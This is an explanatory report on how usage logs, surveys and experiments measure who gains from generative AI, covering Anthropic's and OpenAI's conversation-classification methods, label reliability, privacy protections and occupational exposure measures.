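# Who benefits from AI: what usage data, surveys and experiments can show

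## What does it mean to benefit from AI, and how can it be measured?

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code, images and other material in response to requests in ordinary language. Its best-known products are chatbots such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, and Claude, from its competitor Anthropic. People use them to draft letters, write programs, study and get advice, and firms build the underlying models into their own software. Economists, statistical agencies and AI companies have tried to work out which workers, income groups and countries are better off as a result. They draw on records of chatbot conversations, surveys of people and firms, and experiments that compare people with and without AI.

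Usage data, surveys and experiments often seem to conflict on who benefits from AI, partly because the word "benefit" is ambiguous. Commentators cite the number of chatbot users in a country, how fast people write with a chatbot, and wage trends in jobs where chatbots are common, all as evidence of who benefits. These measure different things, and a group can do well on one and badly on another.

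### From access to a gain that stays with the user

A user benefits from AI only if four conditions are met. The person needs access, which means a device and a connection, a product that works in their country and language, a price they can afford and, at work, an employer who allows it. They have to use it, and the use has to bring a gain, which may be time, better work, income, health or learning. They also have to keep at least part of that gain instead of passing it all to an employer, a customer or the company that supplies the AI.

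Research on the internet covered the first three of these steps in order. In the late 1990s, scholars began writing about "digital divides", at first meaning the gap between people with and without computers and internet connections. Later work turned to a "second-level" divide among people already online, who differed in how often they used the internet, for what purposes and with what skill. Van Deursen and Helsper (2015), in *The third-level digital divide*, then named differences in tangible outcomes and asked who benefits most from being online. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) applies the first two levels to AI, and *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), a study of Italian-speaking adults, sketches what the third might look like. Whether people keep what they gain is more a question for the economics of wages and competition.

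Suppose a translator uses AI to do in six hours a job that used to take ten. If she works for herself and her clients keep paying the old price, she gains four hours. Once every translator has the same tool, clients can insist on lower prices, and the gain moves to them. If she is on a salary, the four hours go first to her employer. The AI company can also collect some of the gain by raising its subscription price. She uses AI the same way in all these cases, so a log of her conversations would not show who benefited.

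The employer has choices too. It can share a gain through higher wages or shorter hours, use it to expand output and employment, or cut staff and keep the surplus (*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, 2026). Economic theory does not settle which will happen. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) suggest in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* that whether a worker who uses AI will earn more may depend on whether the worker or the firm took the initiative, whether AI draws the worker away from more valuable tasks, whether workers enjoy the tool enough to accept it instead of a pay rise, and how the workplace sets wages. Economists use the term pass-through for the share of a productivity gain that reaches workers as higher pay. A worker's total share can be larger, since part of the gain may come as shorter hours.

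When people use AI outside paid work, they have no employer to share the gain with, and much of it never turns into money. Someone who uses a free chatbot to understand a confusing tenancy agreement may value the explanation highly and pay nothing for it. Economists call the value people get from a product beyond what they pay "consumer surplus". Wage statistics don't include it, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, treats it as part of the value of AI.

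### The four steps as one product

For a group of people, the steps combine into a multiplication:

**benefit = people × share who use AI × yearly gain per user × share of the gain kept**

Two invented groups show how it behaves.

| | Group A | Group B | A relative to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Share who use AI | 60% | 30% | 2 |
| Yearly gain per user | $2,000 | $1,000 | 2 |
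| Share of the gain kept | one half | one fifth | 2.5 |
| Benefit | $60,000 | $6,000 | 10 |

Group A has twice Group B's use but ten times its benefit, because the ratios multiply (2 × 2 × 2.5). A programme that raised Group B's use to 60% would double its benefit to $12,000, still a fifth of Group A's. The factors can also offset one another. If Group B's 30 users each gained $4,000 and kept half, the group's benefit would be $60,000, the same as Group A's, even with half as many users.

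Access is included in the share who use AI, so it has no factor of its own. Group B's 30% could mean that everyone has access and 30% use AI, or that 40% have access and three quarters of them use it. Cheaper subscriptions might help in the second case and do very little in the first.

The gain per user is an average over very different people. Each person's gain depends on intensity, or how much they use AI, and it can be negative for someone who acts on a wrong answer or who hands in a better essay but learns less from writing it. Subscription fees have to be subtracted. Multiplying the gain per user by the number of users also leaves out people who do not use AI but are affected by it, such as a client who pays less for a translation or a junior translator whom an agency no longer hires. An account of a whole economy has to add these effects separately.

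Fan and Nguyen (2026) calculate something close to the first three factors in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, a working paper of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). They multiply the number of AI conversations on a task by the hours AI saves per conversation and by the hourly wage in the matching occupation. For modifying existing software, they start from 3.54 hours without AI and 0.30 hours with it. The 3.24 hours saved, at $50.89 an hour for American computer and mathematical work, are worth about $165 per conversation.

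The method depends heavily on two assumptions. Both durations are Claude's estimates, not timings of people at work, and every freed hour is valued at the full wage, whatever the worker does with it. Fan and Nguyen also leave open the last factor, which is whether workers or firms end up with the value.

### Putting a number on unequal shares

The Gini coefficient summarizes how unequally something is distributed in one number, from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to nearly 1, where one person has everything. Statisticians mostly apply it to income, but it also works for AI use. Our World in Data's *Measuring inequality* (2023) defines it as the expected gap between two randomly chosen people, divided by twice the average amount.

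Suppose two groups of equal size account for 70% and 30% of all AI use, and everyone within a group uses it equally. If average use is 1, each member of the first group uses 1.4 and each member of the second uses 0.6. Two people chosen at random are from the same group half the time, when their use is equal, and from different groups the other half, when it differs by 0.8. The average difference is therefore 0.4, and half of that is the Gini coefficient, 0.2. With two equal groups, subtracting one half from the larger share gives the same result (0.7 − 0.5).

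In the earlier example of Groups A and B, Group A has two thirds of the users, so the shortcut gives a Gini of about 0.17 for users. Group A also has 91% of the benefit, which gives a Gini of about 0.41 for benefit. An analyst who had only the Gini for users would think the two groups much closer in benefit than they are.

Two equal-sized groups can never produce a Gini coefficient above 0.5, even if one of them has everything, because the calculation ignores differences inside each group. *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026) applies the coefficient to Claude use per head across American states, so it can't distinguish a state where a few engineers do all the prompting from one where everybody does a little. Our World in Data points out that the coefficient is also rather insensitive to changes at the very top of a distribution, which means it can miss gains that go to a handful of people.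 And with two equal-sized groups, it is 0.2 whether the richer or the poorer one has 70% of the total. For that reason, Fan and Nguyen use a related index that first ranks occupations by wage. A positive value means AI's time savings go disproportionately to better-paid occupations, and a negative value means the reverse.

### Which instrument measures which factor

Researchers can get the size of a group from population statistics. They rely on usage indices, surveys and experiments to estimate how much the group uses AI and how much it gains from it.

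A usage index is a regularly published statistic that an AI provider computes from its own records. The Anthropic Economic Index is the main example. OpenAI researchers and academic colleagues did a similar one-off analysis in *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which classified a large sample of messages. Such records show how much people use a product, where, and for what, in more detail than anyone could recall in an interview. They are a poor guide to what share of a group uses AI because, as Humlum and Vestergaard note, a provider's data omit people who use a rival's chatbot or none at all. Coverage is partial even within one company, as *How People Use ChatGPT* includes the consumer plans but not the versions for businesses and universities.

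Usage records also don't show what happens after a conversation ends. In June, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it had lacked visibility into Claude's impact outside user sessions, and reported the first results of a user survey it had launched in April to help fill that gap.

Analysts use tasks to connect conversations with jobs. They treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks. An accountant, for example, prepares tax returns, checks ledgers and explains the results to clients. The *Task Statements* file in O*NET, a US government database of nearly 1,000 occupations, lists 18,838 tasks, each linked to exactly one occupation.

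Surveys are well suited to measuring the share of people who use AI, because researchers can sample a known population, including non-users, and ask about every product at once. They can also ask how much time AI saves, which gives a rough figure for the gain per user, though Chatterji and colleagues warn that there are reasons to expect bias in what people report about their own use. Fan and Nguyen point out that surveys of firms are further limited because a firm can report that it has adopted AI without revealing which tasks the AI performs or which employees save time.

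Experiments are the best way to measure the gain per user. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets AI, so researchers can attribute a difference in speed or quality between the groups to the AI. But the researchers also hand out the tool, often choose the task and may show participants how to do it. In *Who Uses AI (and How)?*, Alex Imas and a co-author argue that such studies therefore measure the potential gain, whereas the gain people actually realise depends on who takes up AI, how well they use it and what support they get.

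Usage data, surveys and experiments can all suffer from selection bias, which arises when the people observed differ systematically from the people one wants to know about. If programmers happen to prefer one chatbot, its logs will overstate programming's share of all AI use. If people who take up AI already earned more than their colleagues, a comparison of the two groups' pay will attribute to AI a difference that existed before they used it. Random assignment deals with the second problem among a trial's participants, but the people who agree to take part may still differ from everyone else.

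These instruments are not much use for measuring the last factor, the share of the gain kept, which requires official pay statistics, payroll data and company accounts. In the United States, for example, the *Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages*, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, draws mainly on state unemployment insurance records and covers more than 95% of jobs. Company accounts show revenue and profit. Neither source records who uses AI, so researchers have to link them to one that does.

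Denmark's national statistics office invited workers in 11 occupations to answer a survey about chatbots, and Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to monthly records of each person's earnings, hours and occupation, which come from the tax authorities. This avoids relying on people's own judgement of whether AI has raised their pay. The financial data on firms ran only to 2022, so the study concentrates on workers and shows less about owners.

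To calculate the whole product, we have to take the factors from different sources, and multiplying them makes sense only if they describe the same people, the same period and similar tools. We can infer little about lawyers who use a much stronger system in 2026 from a gain measured in a trial with call-centre staff in 2023. A trial's average also usually covers everyone who received the tool, including people who would never have chosen it, while the formula needs the average gain among people who use AI by choice or because their employer requires it. That gain could be higher than the trial's average if people who expect to benefit are more likely to use AI, or lower because most users get much less instruction than trial participants often receive.

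## How are private conversations turned into usage statistics?

AI companies can't just give researchers their conversation records to read, because people type medical worries and company secrets into chatbots and there are too many messages. Chatterji and colleagues put ChatGPT's traffic at 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. Instead, Anthropic and OpenAI have an AI model read a sample of conversations and label each one, and their researchers work with the totals. Those totals depend heavily on how the company draws the sample, which questions the model answers about each conversation, and what the company counts.

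Suppose a nurse's kitchen floods and her insurer refuses part of the claim. She pastes a draft reply into a chatbot and types "rewrite this insurance letter". She asks for a shorter version, then thanks the chatbot. The two companies would process this conversation quite differently.

### How Clio reads and groups conversations

Anthropic built Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights, to learn what people do with Claude without having staff read their conversations. The process starts with a sample. For its January report, Anthropic drew one million conversations from the Free, Pro and Max plans of Claude.ai and one million records from its API, all from 13 to 20 November 2025. The nurse's letter could be in that sample if she used her own account, but not if she used an enterprise plan at her hospital.

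Claude then answers a set of questions about each conversation, as Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) explain in *Clio*. One question is what task the user wants done, and Claude is told to omit private information from its answer. For the nurse, the answer might be "revise a letter to a home insurer about water damage", without her name or policy number.

A second program converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm called k-means then uses these numbers to sort the answers into groups. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. For the remaining groups, a model writes a title and a short description, and another model removes groups whose descriptions still contain private information. An analyst might see a group called "Draft correspondence with insurers" and its share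 of all conversations. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run of 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81.

Grouping conversations is good at finding uses that nobody thought to ask about, but much worse at measuring how common they are. In 2026 Anthropic let three outside research teams design studies with the tool, and it warned them in the appendix to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that two runs on the same data produce different groups. Each conversation also goes into only one group, although about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. The appendix recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is, and most of the Economic Index's main figures come from these.

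### From a letter to an occupation

The most important fixed categories are the O*NET tasks. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), the first paper in Anthropic's index, matched more than four million Claude conversations to them. Because there are nearly 19,000 tasks, Claude classifies each conversation by working down a tree from broad kinds of work to a single task.

O*NET lists only paid work, so it has no entry for arguing with your own insurer. Claude might match the nurse's letter to an editor's task of rewriting text to make it more readable, or to a clerk's task of composing letters about damage claims. Either way, the conversation would not be counted under nursing. Similarly, most of the conversations that Anthropic files under "Educational Instruction and Library", an occupational group of teachers and librarians, are people getting help with coursework.

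The results also depend on how loosely the model matches chats to tasks. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026), an outside project that matches public chat records to O*NET tasks, instructed its model to reject only tasks with no conceivable connection to the chat. That instruction makes AI use look more widespread across occupations than a stricter one would.

Anthropic's user survey, published in June, gives further evidence of the gap between tasks and jobs. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Managers may be especially likely to answer surveys, but many of them are probably using Claude for writing, analysis or code, which are counted under other occupations in the index. Chatterji and colleagues used a more direct method to study the occupations of about 130,000 ChatGPT users. An outside vendor matched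 the accounts to publicly available employment data, and the researchers could run only approved queries that returned totals. This method shows people's actual occupations, but only for users whose employment data is public.

Besides the task, Claude labels how people work with it, using the index's five interaction types. Two count as automation. In "directive" use, Claude completes a task with little back-and-forth, and in a "feedback loop", the user hands over a task and supplies feedback as needed. The other three, "learning", "task iteration" and "validation" (asking for comments on one's own work), count as augmentation. In the 2025 paper, 57% of use counted as augmentation and 43% as automation.

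Automation and augmentation are hard to tell apart. Anthropic's example of a feedback loop is a request to edit an email followed by a request to make it more casual, so the nurse's conversation would probably count as automation, even though she wrote the draft and decided what to change. Another reader could call it task iteration, which counts as augmentation. The results also depend on which model does the labelling. Augmentation on Claude.ai rose from 47% to 52% between August and November 2025, but Anthropic had switched from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 for the labelling. It says that such switches tend to have modest effects, but a five-point rise is small enough that the switch could explain some or all of it.

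In January, Anthropic added five groups of measures that it calls "economic primitives". For the nurse's letter, the labels might look like this.

| Measure | What Claude estimates | Possible label for the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Work, coursework or personal | Personal |
| Complexity | Time needed without and with AI; whether there are several tasks | 40 minutes without, 5 with; one task |
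| Skill | Years of education needed to understand the request and the reply; whether the user could have managed alone | 11 and 12 years; yes |
| Autonomy | How much Claude decides for itself, from 1 to 5 | 2 |
| Success | Whether Claude completed the task | Yes |

Autonomy differs from automation. Someone who asks Claude to translate a paragraph into French hands over the whole job but leaves Claude few decisions to make.

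An obvious weakness of the success label is that Claude is judging its own work. It rated 67% of Claude.ai conversations as successful, including 78% of those about managing everyday life and 61% of those about software development. The nurse's conversation would probably count as a success because she got a shorter letter and said thank you, but the record doesn't show whether the insurer then paid. Anthropic compared the label with human ratings on a small set of transcripts that users had submitted with feedback, and Claude's answers to a simple question matched the ratings better than its answers to an elaborate one. This suggests that Claude can often recognise a conversation that went well, but it doesn't show that Claude can tell whether the user gained anything.

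### The same letter at OpenAI

OpenAI's researchers label single messages. Chatterji and colleagues sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and picked one message from each. They excluded deleted conversations and users who had opted out of model training, had given their age as under 18 or were not logged in. A tool called Privacy Filter removed personal details, and a small model, GPT-5 mini, then labelled the message. The model was also given up to ten earlier messages, because a request such as "10 more" is unclear on its own.

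If the sample picks up the nurse's first message, the model has to decide whether it is likely to be part of paid work. The prompt includes "rewrite this HR complaint" as an example of a work message, and her request is very similar, so the model could easily label it as work. The topic would be writing and the intent "doing", meaning she wants ChatGPT to produce something. If the sample picks up her thank-you instead, the intent becomes "expressing" and the topic may become greetings and chitchat.

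ChatGPT users don't state their gender in these data, so the researchers infer it from first names. OpenAI Signals, the regularly updated series that grew out of the study, uses a name only if more than 95% of the people who have it are of one gender. OpenAI says in its first data dictionary that the result describes names, not how people identify themselves. The method excludes names common to both sexes and names missing from the reference lists, which could affect some countries more than others.

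Location is also a proxy. Chatterji and colleagues used the country where the account was registered, while Signals uses the country associated with the request. Requests are usually located by IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. This can be misleading when people travel or use a virtual private network. Microsoft's estimates of national use start from devices instead.

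### What is being counted

Among ten users, nine might each have one conversation about a letter, with three messages and 2,000 tokens. The tenth might be a programmer who has six conversations, each with 20 messages and 50,000 tokens.

| Unit | Letters | Programming | Letters as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Conversations | 9 | 6 | 60% |
| Messages | 27 | 120 | 18% |
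| Tokens | 18,000 | 300,000 | 6% |

All four percentages are correct. Counting people comes closest to the use rate, while the other three measures mix the use rate with intensity. Tokens are the best guide to how much computing power people use, but they give more weight to some kinds of work. In Anthropic's June data, conversations about building apps used more than three times as many tokens as the median work conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth as many. A claim that AI is "mostly used for" something is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the unit.

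The OpenAI study takes one message from each sampled conversation, so a message in a short conversation is more likely to be selected than one in a long conversation. The weights the researchers describe adjust for how many messages people sent each day, but not for the length of conversations. The published "shares of messages" therefore fall somewhere between shares of messages and shares of conversations.

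The analyst also has to choose whether to label the user's goal or the chatbot's activity, and the choice can change the count. The nurse is trying to settle a claim, while the chatbot is editing. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a study of Microsoft's workplace chatbot M365 Copilot Chat, labelled both and found an average of 1.68 work activities per conversation in users' goals and 3.26, nearly twice as many, in what Copilot did.

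### Why agents broke the older method

In January, Anthropic could follow a Claude.ai conversation from start to finish, but it could not link API requests to one another, so each API record held one request and one reply. This works well enough when a firm has Claude sort a thousand emails, since each email is a separate task.

The older method works badly for agents, which are AI systems that carry out a job in many steps using tools. Suppose the nurse asks an agent to handle the whole claim. It reads the policy, lists the damage, looks up prices, drafts the letter and checks it, making 30 API calls along the way. The older method could record this one job as 30 separate uses. Claude would label each one without seeing the rest, so one might look like price research and another like clerical work. Each would get a short time estimate, and it would be hard to tell whether any of them had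 succeeded.

The January figures fit this pattern. Claude estimated that API tasks would take a person 1.7 hours without AI, compared with 3.1 hours for Claude.ai tasks, and rated only 49% of the API tasks successful. But firms also send different work through the API, and chat users can correct mistakes as they go, so the data can't show how much of the gap comes from splitting jobs into pieces.

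Counting people's messages creates the opposite error by making people who delegate more to AI appear to use it less. In Anthropic's June report, the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session that did so in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, contained one human prompt.

The June report dealt with some of this by analysing whole sessions in Claude Code and in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. It also introduced a label, with more than 30 categories, for what each conversation produces, such as a document, an app or an explanation. The classifier found such an output in 93% of chat and Cowork conversations. Outputs are easier to compare across products than series of steps, because the same kind of letter might take three messages in one product and 30 calls in another. On a five-point scale, the AI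 had 0.37 points more autonomy in Claude Code sessions than in chat and Cowork, and about two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more on the same tasks.

Anthropic also replaced its seven-day samples with continuous sampling. Tax conversations were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Personal use rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. A one-week sample in November would include the weekend rise but miss the tax peak.

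### How often are the labels wrong?

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew in advance. It identified the right broad category 94% of the time, against 5% for random guessing. This is a good result, but the test was easy because a model wrote each conversation to fit a category, and real conversations are less tidy. When the researchers checked real groupings by hand, about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit their group's description. Both results concern topics, and Anthropic says they should not be used to support claims about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions, which the 2024 paper did not test.

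For other labels, researchers usually compare the model with people. They report the percentage of agreement and a statistic called kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. *Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan* (2026) classified ChatGPT conversations as work, coursework or personal. One author labelled a sample of 194 without seeing the model's answers, and agreement with the model was high, at 88% with a kappa of 0.82. The model's most common mistake was labelling personal conversations as work, as could happen with the nurse's letter. It did this 15 times, which would overstate the work share in the sample by nearly eight percentage points if there were no errors in the opposite direction.

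Several studies, including *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, depend on labels for occupational tasks, but these labels are less reliable, and people disagree about them too. In *Working with AI* (2025), a study of Microsoft's Copilot, pairs of human raters who judged which work activities matched a conversation had kappas of only 0.41 to 0.58. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) studied the tools that agents use to act on other software. It asked 14 people to assign these tools to broad areas of work without seeing Claude's choice. They agreed with Claude on 74% of tools, and less reliably on finer categories. The paper notes that some earlier checks showed raters the model's answer and asked only whether it was acceptable, which is a much easier test to pass.

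Chatterji and colleagues checked their prompts on 149 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that users had agreed to share. Agreement between their human raters (kappa) was 0.46 on topic and 0.13 on whether the user seemed satisfied. Agreement as low as 0.13 leaves no reliable standard for judging the model. WildChat may also be unrepresentative of private conversations. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), some questions that worked on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude traffic, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use.

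Researchers can also check such measures against outside data. Anthropic found that occupations whose tasks drew prompts needing more years of education also employ more graduates. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that Claude's estimates of how long tasks take were correlated with known times from an earlier study of software developers. But this only shows that Claude ranks tasks by length in roughly the right order, since the correlation would be just as strong if Claude doubled every estimate.

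Errors in these labels affect the dollar values that economists calculate from them. Fan and Nguyen's estimate of $165 per software conversation would fall to about $75 if the work took half as long without AI as Claude estimated and the time with AI stayed the same. Comparisons between groups are more reliable than absolute values, provided that Claude makes similar errors for both groups.

### Can the totals leak personal facts?

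Clio has several layers of protection but no mathematical guarantee of privacy. Tamkin and colleagues audited a run of 5,000 conversations and found no private information in the final groups. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked their own copy of the system, using invented patients. They found that an outsider who could add conversations to the sample and already knew a few facts about a person could recover that person's medical history in up to 65% of cases. When the attack produced an answer, it was almost never wrong. With Claude models running the system, the attack recovered the history in 26% of cases in a sample of 1,000 conversations, but in only 2% in a sample of 100,000.

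Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, because an attacker would not know when a study was sampling conversations or what it was about, and the planted conversations would have to be randomly selected from a huge volume of traffic. It also gave its published results to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who failed to identify any user in two weeks. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider an attacker with inside knowledge of a study, which becomes more plausible as Anthropic lets more outsiders design studies. Anthropic's real samples are larger than the ones they attacked, so the risk to any one user is probably small. But their results show that removing names and grouping similar conversations can't rule out a leak.

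Differential privacy provides a formal guarantee by adding random noise to published figures so that no single record can change them much. OpenAI uses it for Signals, with a privacy parameter ε of 2. Apart from a tiny allowance for failure, adding or removing any one message can change the probability of a published result by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4.

The added noise reduces accuracy more in small categories than in large ones. One message can appear in up to 21 of OpenAI's tables, with a weight of up to 1.5 in each, so its greatest combined effect is √(21 × 1.5²), or about 6.9. With a failure allowance of one in 100,000, the standard formula then gives noise with a standard deviation of about 14 messages in each count. OpenAI can use less because an outsider doesn't know which messages are in the sample. Even the full amount would matter little in a category with 30,000 of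 the month's 100,000 sampled messages, where random sampling already shifts the count by about 145. In a category with 50 messages, it would be twice the sampling error and more than a quarter of the count.

The privacy guarantee covers individual messages rather than people, so someone who discusses an illness in a hundred messages has weaker protection than someone who mentions it once. Written descriptions are harder to protect than counts. *Urania* (2025) produced summaries of chatbot conversations with a formal privacy guarantee, but they were lower in quality than ordinary summaries, and the guarantee applied only to single conversations.

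Minimum group sizes also hide information about small groups. Chatterji and colleagues could not see results for any occupation with fewer than 100 users in their sample, so 99 anaesthesiologists would appear only as part of a broader medical category. Anthropic leaves countries with fewer than 200 sampled conversations out of its comparisons of how people use Claude, which removes many of the countries where use is lowest.

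## Which occupations and wage levels appear in the usage data?

Programmers and other computing and mathematical workers hold about 4% of American jobs, but tasks from their occupations made up 35% of conversations on Claude.ai in early February 2026. Transport, food preparation and construction make up a much smaller share of conversations than of jobs. Usage reported by OpenAI, Microsoft and Google also leans towards office work, but with a much smaller share of coding than on Claude.ai.

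### What people do with Claude

In its March report, Anthropic (2026) compared a week in February with its November sample. The ten most common O*NET tasks fell from 24% of Claude.ai conversations to 19%, partly because programmers were moving work from the chat window to Claude Code, which uses the API. More casual users had also signed up. Personal conversations rose from 35% to 42% of the total, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%, partly because students in some countries were on winter break.

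Anthropic also assigns each task a wage, which is the average hourly pay of the American workers who do it. The average across Claude.ai conversations fell from $49.3 to $47.9, which is still above the national average wage. Most of the fall came from the loss of coding work and an increase in simple questions, such as those about sports results or the weather. A question about last night's score gets the wage of the occupation with the closest task, whether a surgeon or a cashier asks it. We therefore can't learn much from the average about what users earn, or conclude from its fall that lower-paid people have started using Claude.

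On the API, by contrast, the ten most common tasks grew from 28% of traffic in August 2025 to 33% in February, and the average wage associated with API tasks has also risen. Sales work, such as researching potential customers and drafting cold emails, at least doubled its share of traffic between November and February, as did market monitoring and automated trading.

API traffic comes from firms' software, and often nobody in the occupation whose tasks it performs is involved. If a billing chatbot answers 10,000 customers, it adds 10,000 records under the tasks of customer service representatives, who may never have used it. The time saved goes first to the firm that runs the chatbot.

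### ChatGPT and Copilot at work

Chatterji and colleagues classified only 27% of messages on consumer ChatGPT plans as work-related in mid-2025. Among the users they could match to employment records, 57% of messages from people in computing jobs concerned work, compared with 40% from people in non-professional jobs. Both shares are above 27%, probably in part because the matched group leaves out many students and others with no public job history. Writing was the most common work use and made up about half of work messages from managers and business staff. Computing workers asked for technical help more than any other group did. OpenAI's *ChatGPT usage and adoption patterns at work* (2026) shows that over a quarter of American workers say they use ChatGPT for work, as do 45% of those with postgraduate degrees.

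*AI in the Enterprise* estimated that 82% to 89% of the use of Microsoft's M365 Copilot Chat in February 2026 was for work. The paper grouped users by job title, so its figures describe people's actual jobs, unlike most of the Claude figures. Improving existing text accounted for 38% of prompts from real estate staff and 35% from marketing staff, but only 17% from software and IT staff, who used 20% of their prompts for programming. These are shares of each group's own prompts and don't show which group uses Copilot most.

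Editing was also the most common work activity in the study, making up 22% of what users were trying to do. Very few people work as editors, so a task-based index would assign much of this use to the wrong occupation, as with the nurse's insurance letter.

### Does AI use rise with pay?

Two studies seem to disagree about how AI use relates to wages because they measure different things. *Working with AI*, which used Copilot conversations from 2024, found a correlation of only 0.13 between an occupation's wage and its "AI applicability score", which measures how much of a job consists of activities that people already do successfully with Copilot. An activity counts once it passes 0.05% of use. Above that threshold, its weight depends on how often Copilot completes the task, how much of the activity it can cover and how important the activity is to the job, but not on how often the activity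 appears in conversations.

On this score, retail sales workers (0.30) are about level with computer occupations (0.29) and well above top executives (0.11), because much shop work is explaining products to customers. The split between office and physical work is sharper in Microsoft's newer workplace data, where office-based groups score 0.40 or higher, led by computing at 0.64, and physical ones score 0.25 or lower.

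In *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, Google researchers Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026) looked instead at the volume of use, analysing about 15 million interactions with Gemini models over two weeks in April. An occupation with 1% higher median earnings had over 2.5% more use, and the relationship held after the researchers controlled for education. Weighted by conversations, the median salary was around $83,000, roughly $20,000 above the American median.

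Both results can be right because the activities AI can help with are spread across the pay scale, while most actual use is for the tasks of well-paid occupations. Google also inferred occupations from what people typed, so its data don't fully support its conclusion that high earners adopt AI at the highest rates.

Even a correctly matched wage can mislead, because it belongs to the whole occupation. A conversation that matches a financial analyst's simplest task is still assigned an analyst's salary. Iscenko and colleagues rated the expertise each task needs by how specialised the words in its O*NET description are. They found relatively more AI use on tasks needing low to moderate expertise than on those needing the most.

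### Why better-paid work uses more tokens

In June, Anthropic reported that work conversations matched to better-paid occupations use more computation. It ranked occupations by median wage and divided them into thirds. A typical conversation in the best-paid third used 2.07 times as many tokens as one in the lowest-paid third. Users in the top group took 1.53 times as many turns, and Claude wrote 1.34 times as much in each. These two differences multiply to 2.05, almost the whole gap. Anthropic attributes about 44% of the link between wages and tokens to the kind of output, since better-paid occupations more often produce things that take a lot of computation, such as apps.

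Each wage third holds roughly the same number of conversations, and Claude's work leans towards well-paid tasks, so the bottom third does not represent the worst-paid third of American workers. The pattern of higher token use in better-paid work also has large exceptions. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants ($68 an hour against $24), but conversations matched to pharmacists' tasks use about a twentieth as many tokens.

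The finding shows that counting conversations understates how much AI the best-paid work uses. The top and bottom thirds by wage have equal numbers of conversations, but if typical conversations are representative, the top third uses about twice as many tokens as the bottom third. The gap in cost is probably wider, because Anthropic did not adjust the token counts for which model people used. In February, the share of Claude.ai conversations using Opus, then its strongest and most expensive class of model, rose by 1.5 percentage points for every extra $10 in a task's hourly wage.

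Tokens measure what goes into the work, so they don't show how much anyone benefits. Someone may need 15 turns because the project is valuable or because the first 14 answers were wrong. A pharmacist's short question about a drug interaction could be worth more than a long report that nobody reads. Anthropic takes the extra turns as a sign that people in well-paid work are working with Claude rather than being replaced by it. That is plausible, but it doesn't establish that they produce more or earn more as a result.

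Heavy use could itself be an advantage on a flat-rate subscription, because people whose work needs many tokens get more computation for the same fee, at least until they reach the usage limits. API customers instead pay for every token.

### How observed exposure is built, and what it predicts

Usage figures depend on both how many people do a job and how much of the job involves AI. In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic tried to isolate the second factor with a measure they call observed exposure.

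Massenkoff and McCrory start from the task ratings in Eloundou and colleagues' 2023 paper *GPTs are GPTs*. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could make it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if that would take extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. Massenkoff and McCrory count a task as covered if it scores above 0 and has appeared often enough in work-related Claude use. They give fully automated use full weight and augmentation half weight, then average across each occupation's tasks, weighted by the time each takes.

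An invented insurance clerk shows the arithmetic.

| Task | Share of time | Theoretical rating | Seen in Claude work use? | Adds to observed exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter claims data | 40% | 1 | Yes, automated | 40% |
| Draft letters | 20% | 1 | Yes, augmented | 10% |
| Check claims against company records | 25% | 0.5 | No | 0% |
| Inspect damage in person | 15% | 0 | No | 0% |

The clerk's observed exposure is 50%. The theoretical ratings alone would give 72.5%.

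Observed exposure is often much lower than theoretical exposure. In computer and mathematical occupations, the theoretical figure is 94% and the observed one is 33%. Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure of any individual occupation, at 75%, and data entry keyers reach 67%. About 30% of workers, including cooks, bartenders and motorcycle mechanics, have no observed exposure. In the months before ChatGPT's launch, the most exposed quarter of workers earned 47% more on average than this unexposed group.

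Massenkoff and McCrory compared the measure with employment forecasts from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) for 2024 to 2034. For every 10 percentage points of extra observed exposure, forecast growth was 0.6 percentage points lower. The theoretical ratings alone showed no such link, so the usage data added information. The link is weak, though, and it is with forecast rather than actual job growth.

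The evidence on actual outcomes is more limited. Unemployment among the most exposed workers had not risen systematically since late 2022. Workers aged 22 to 25 were 14% less likely than in 2022 to start a job in an exposed occupation, but this result was barely statistically significant. Some of them may instead have stayed in their existing jobs or gone back to school.

High exposure doesn't show whether a group benefits from AI. A programmer whose tasks Claude mostly performs might be producing twice as much or about to lose their job. Massenkoff and McCrory give automation more weight because they designed their measure to detect displacement, so using it to rank who gains would reverse its intended meaning.

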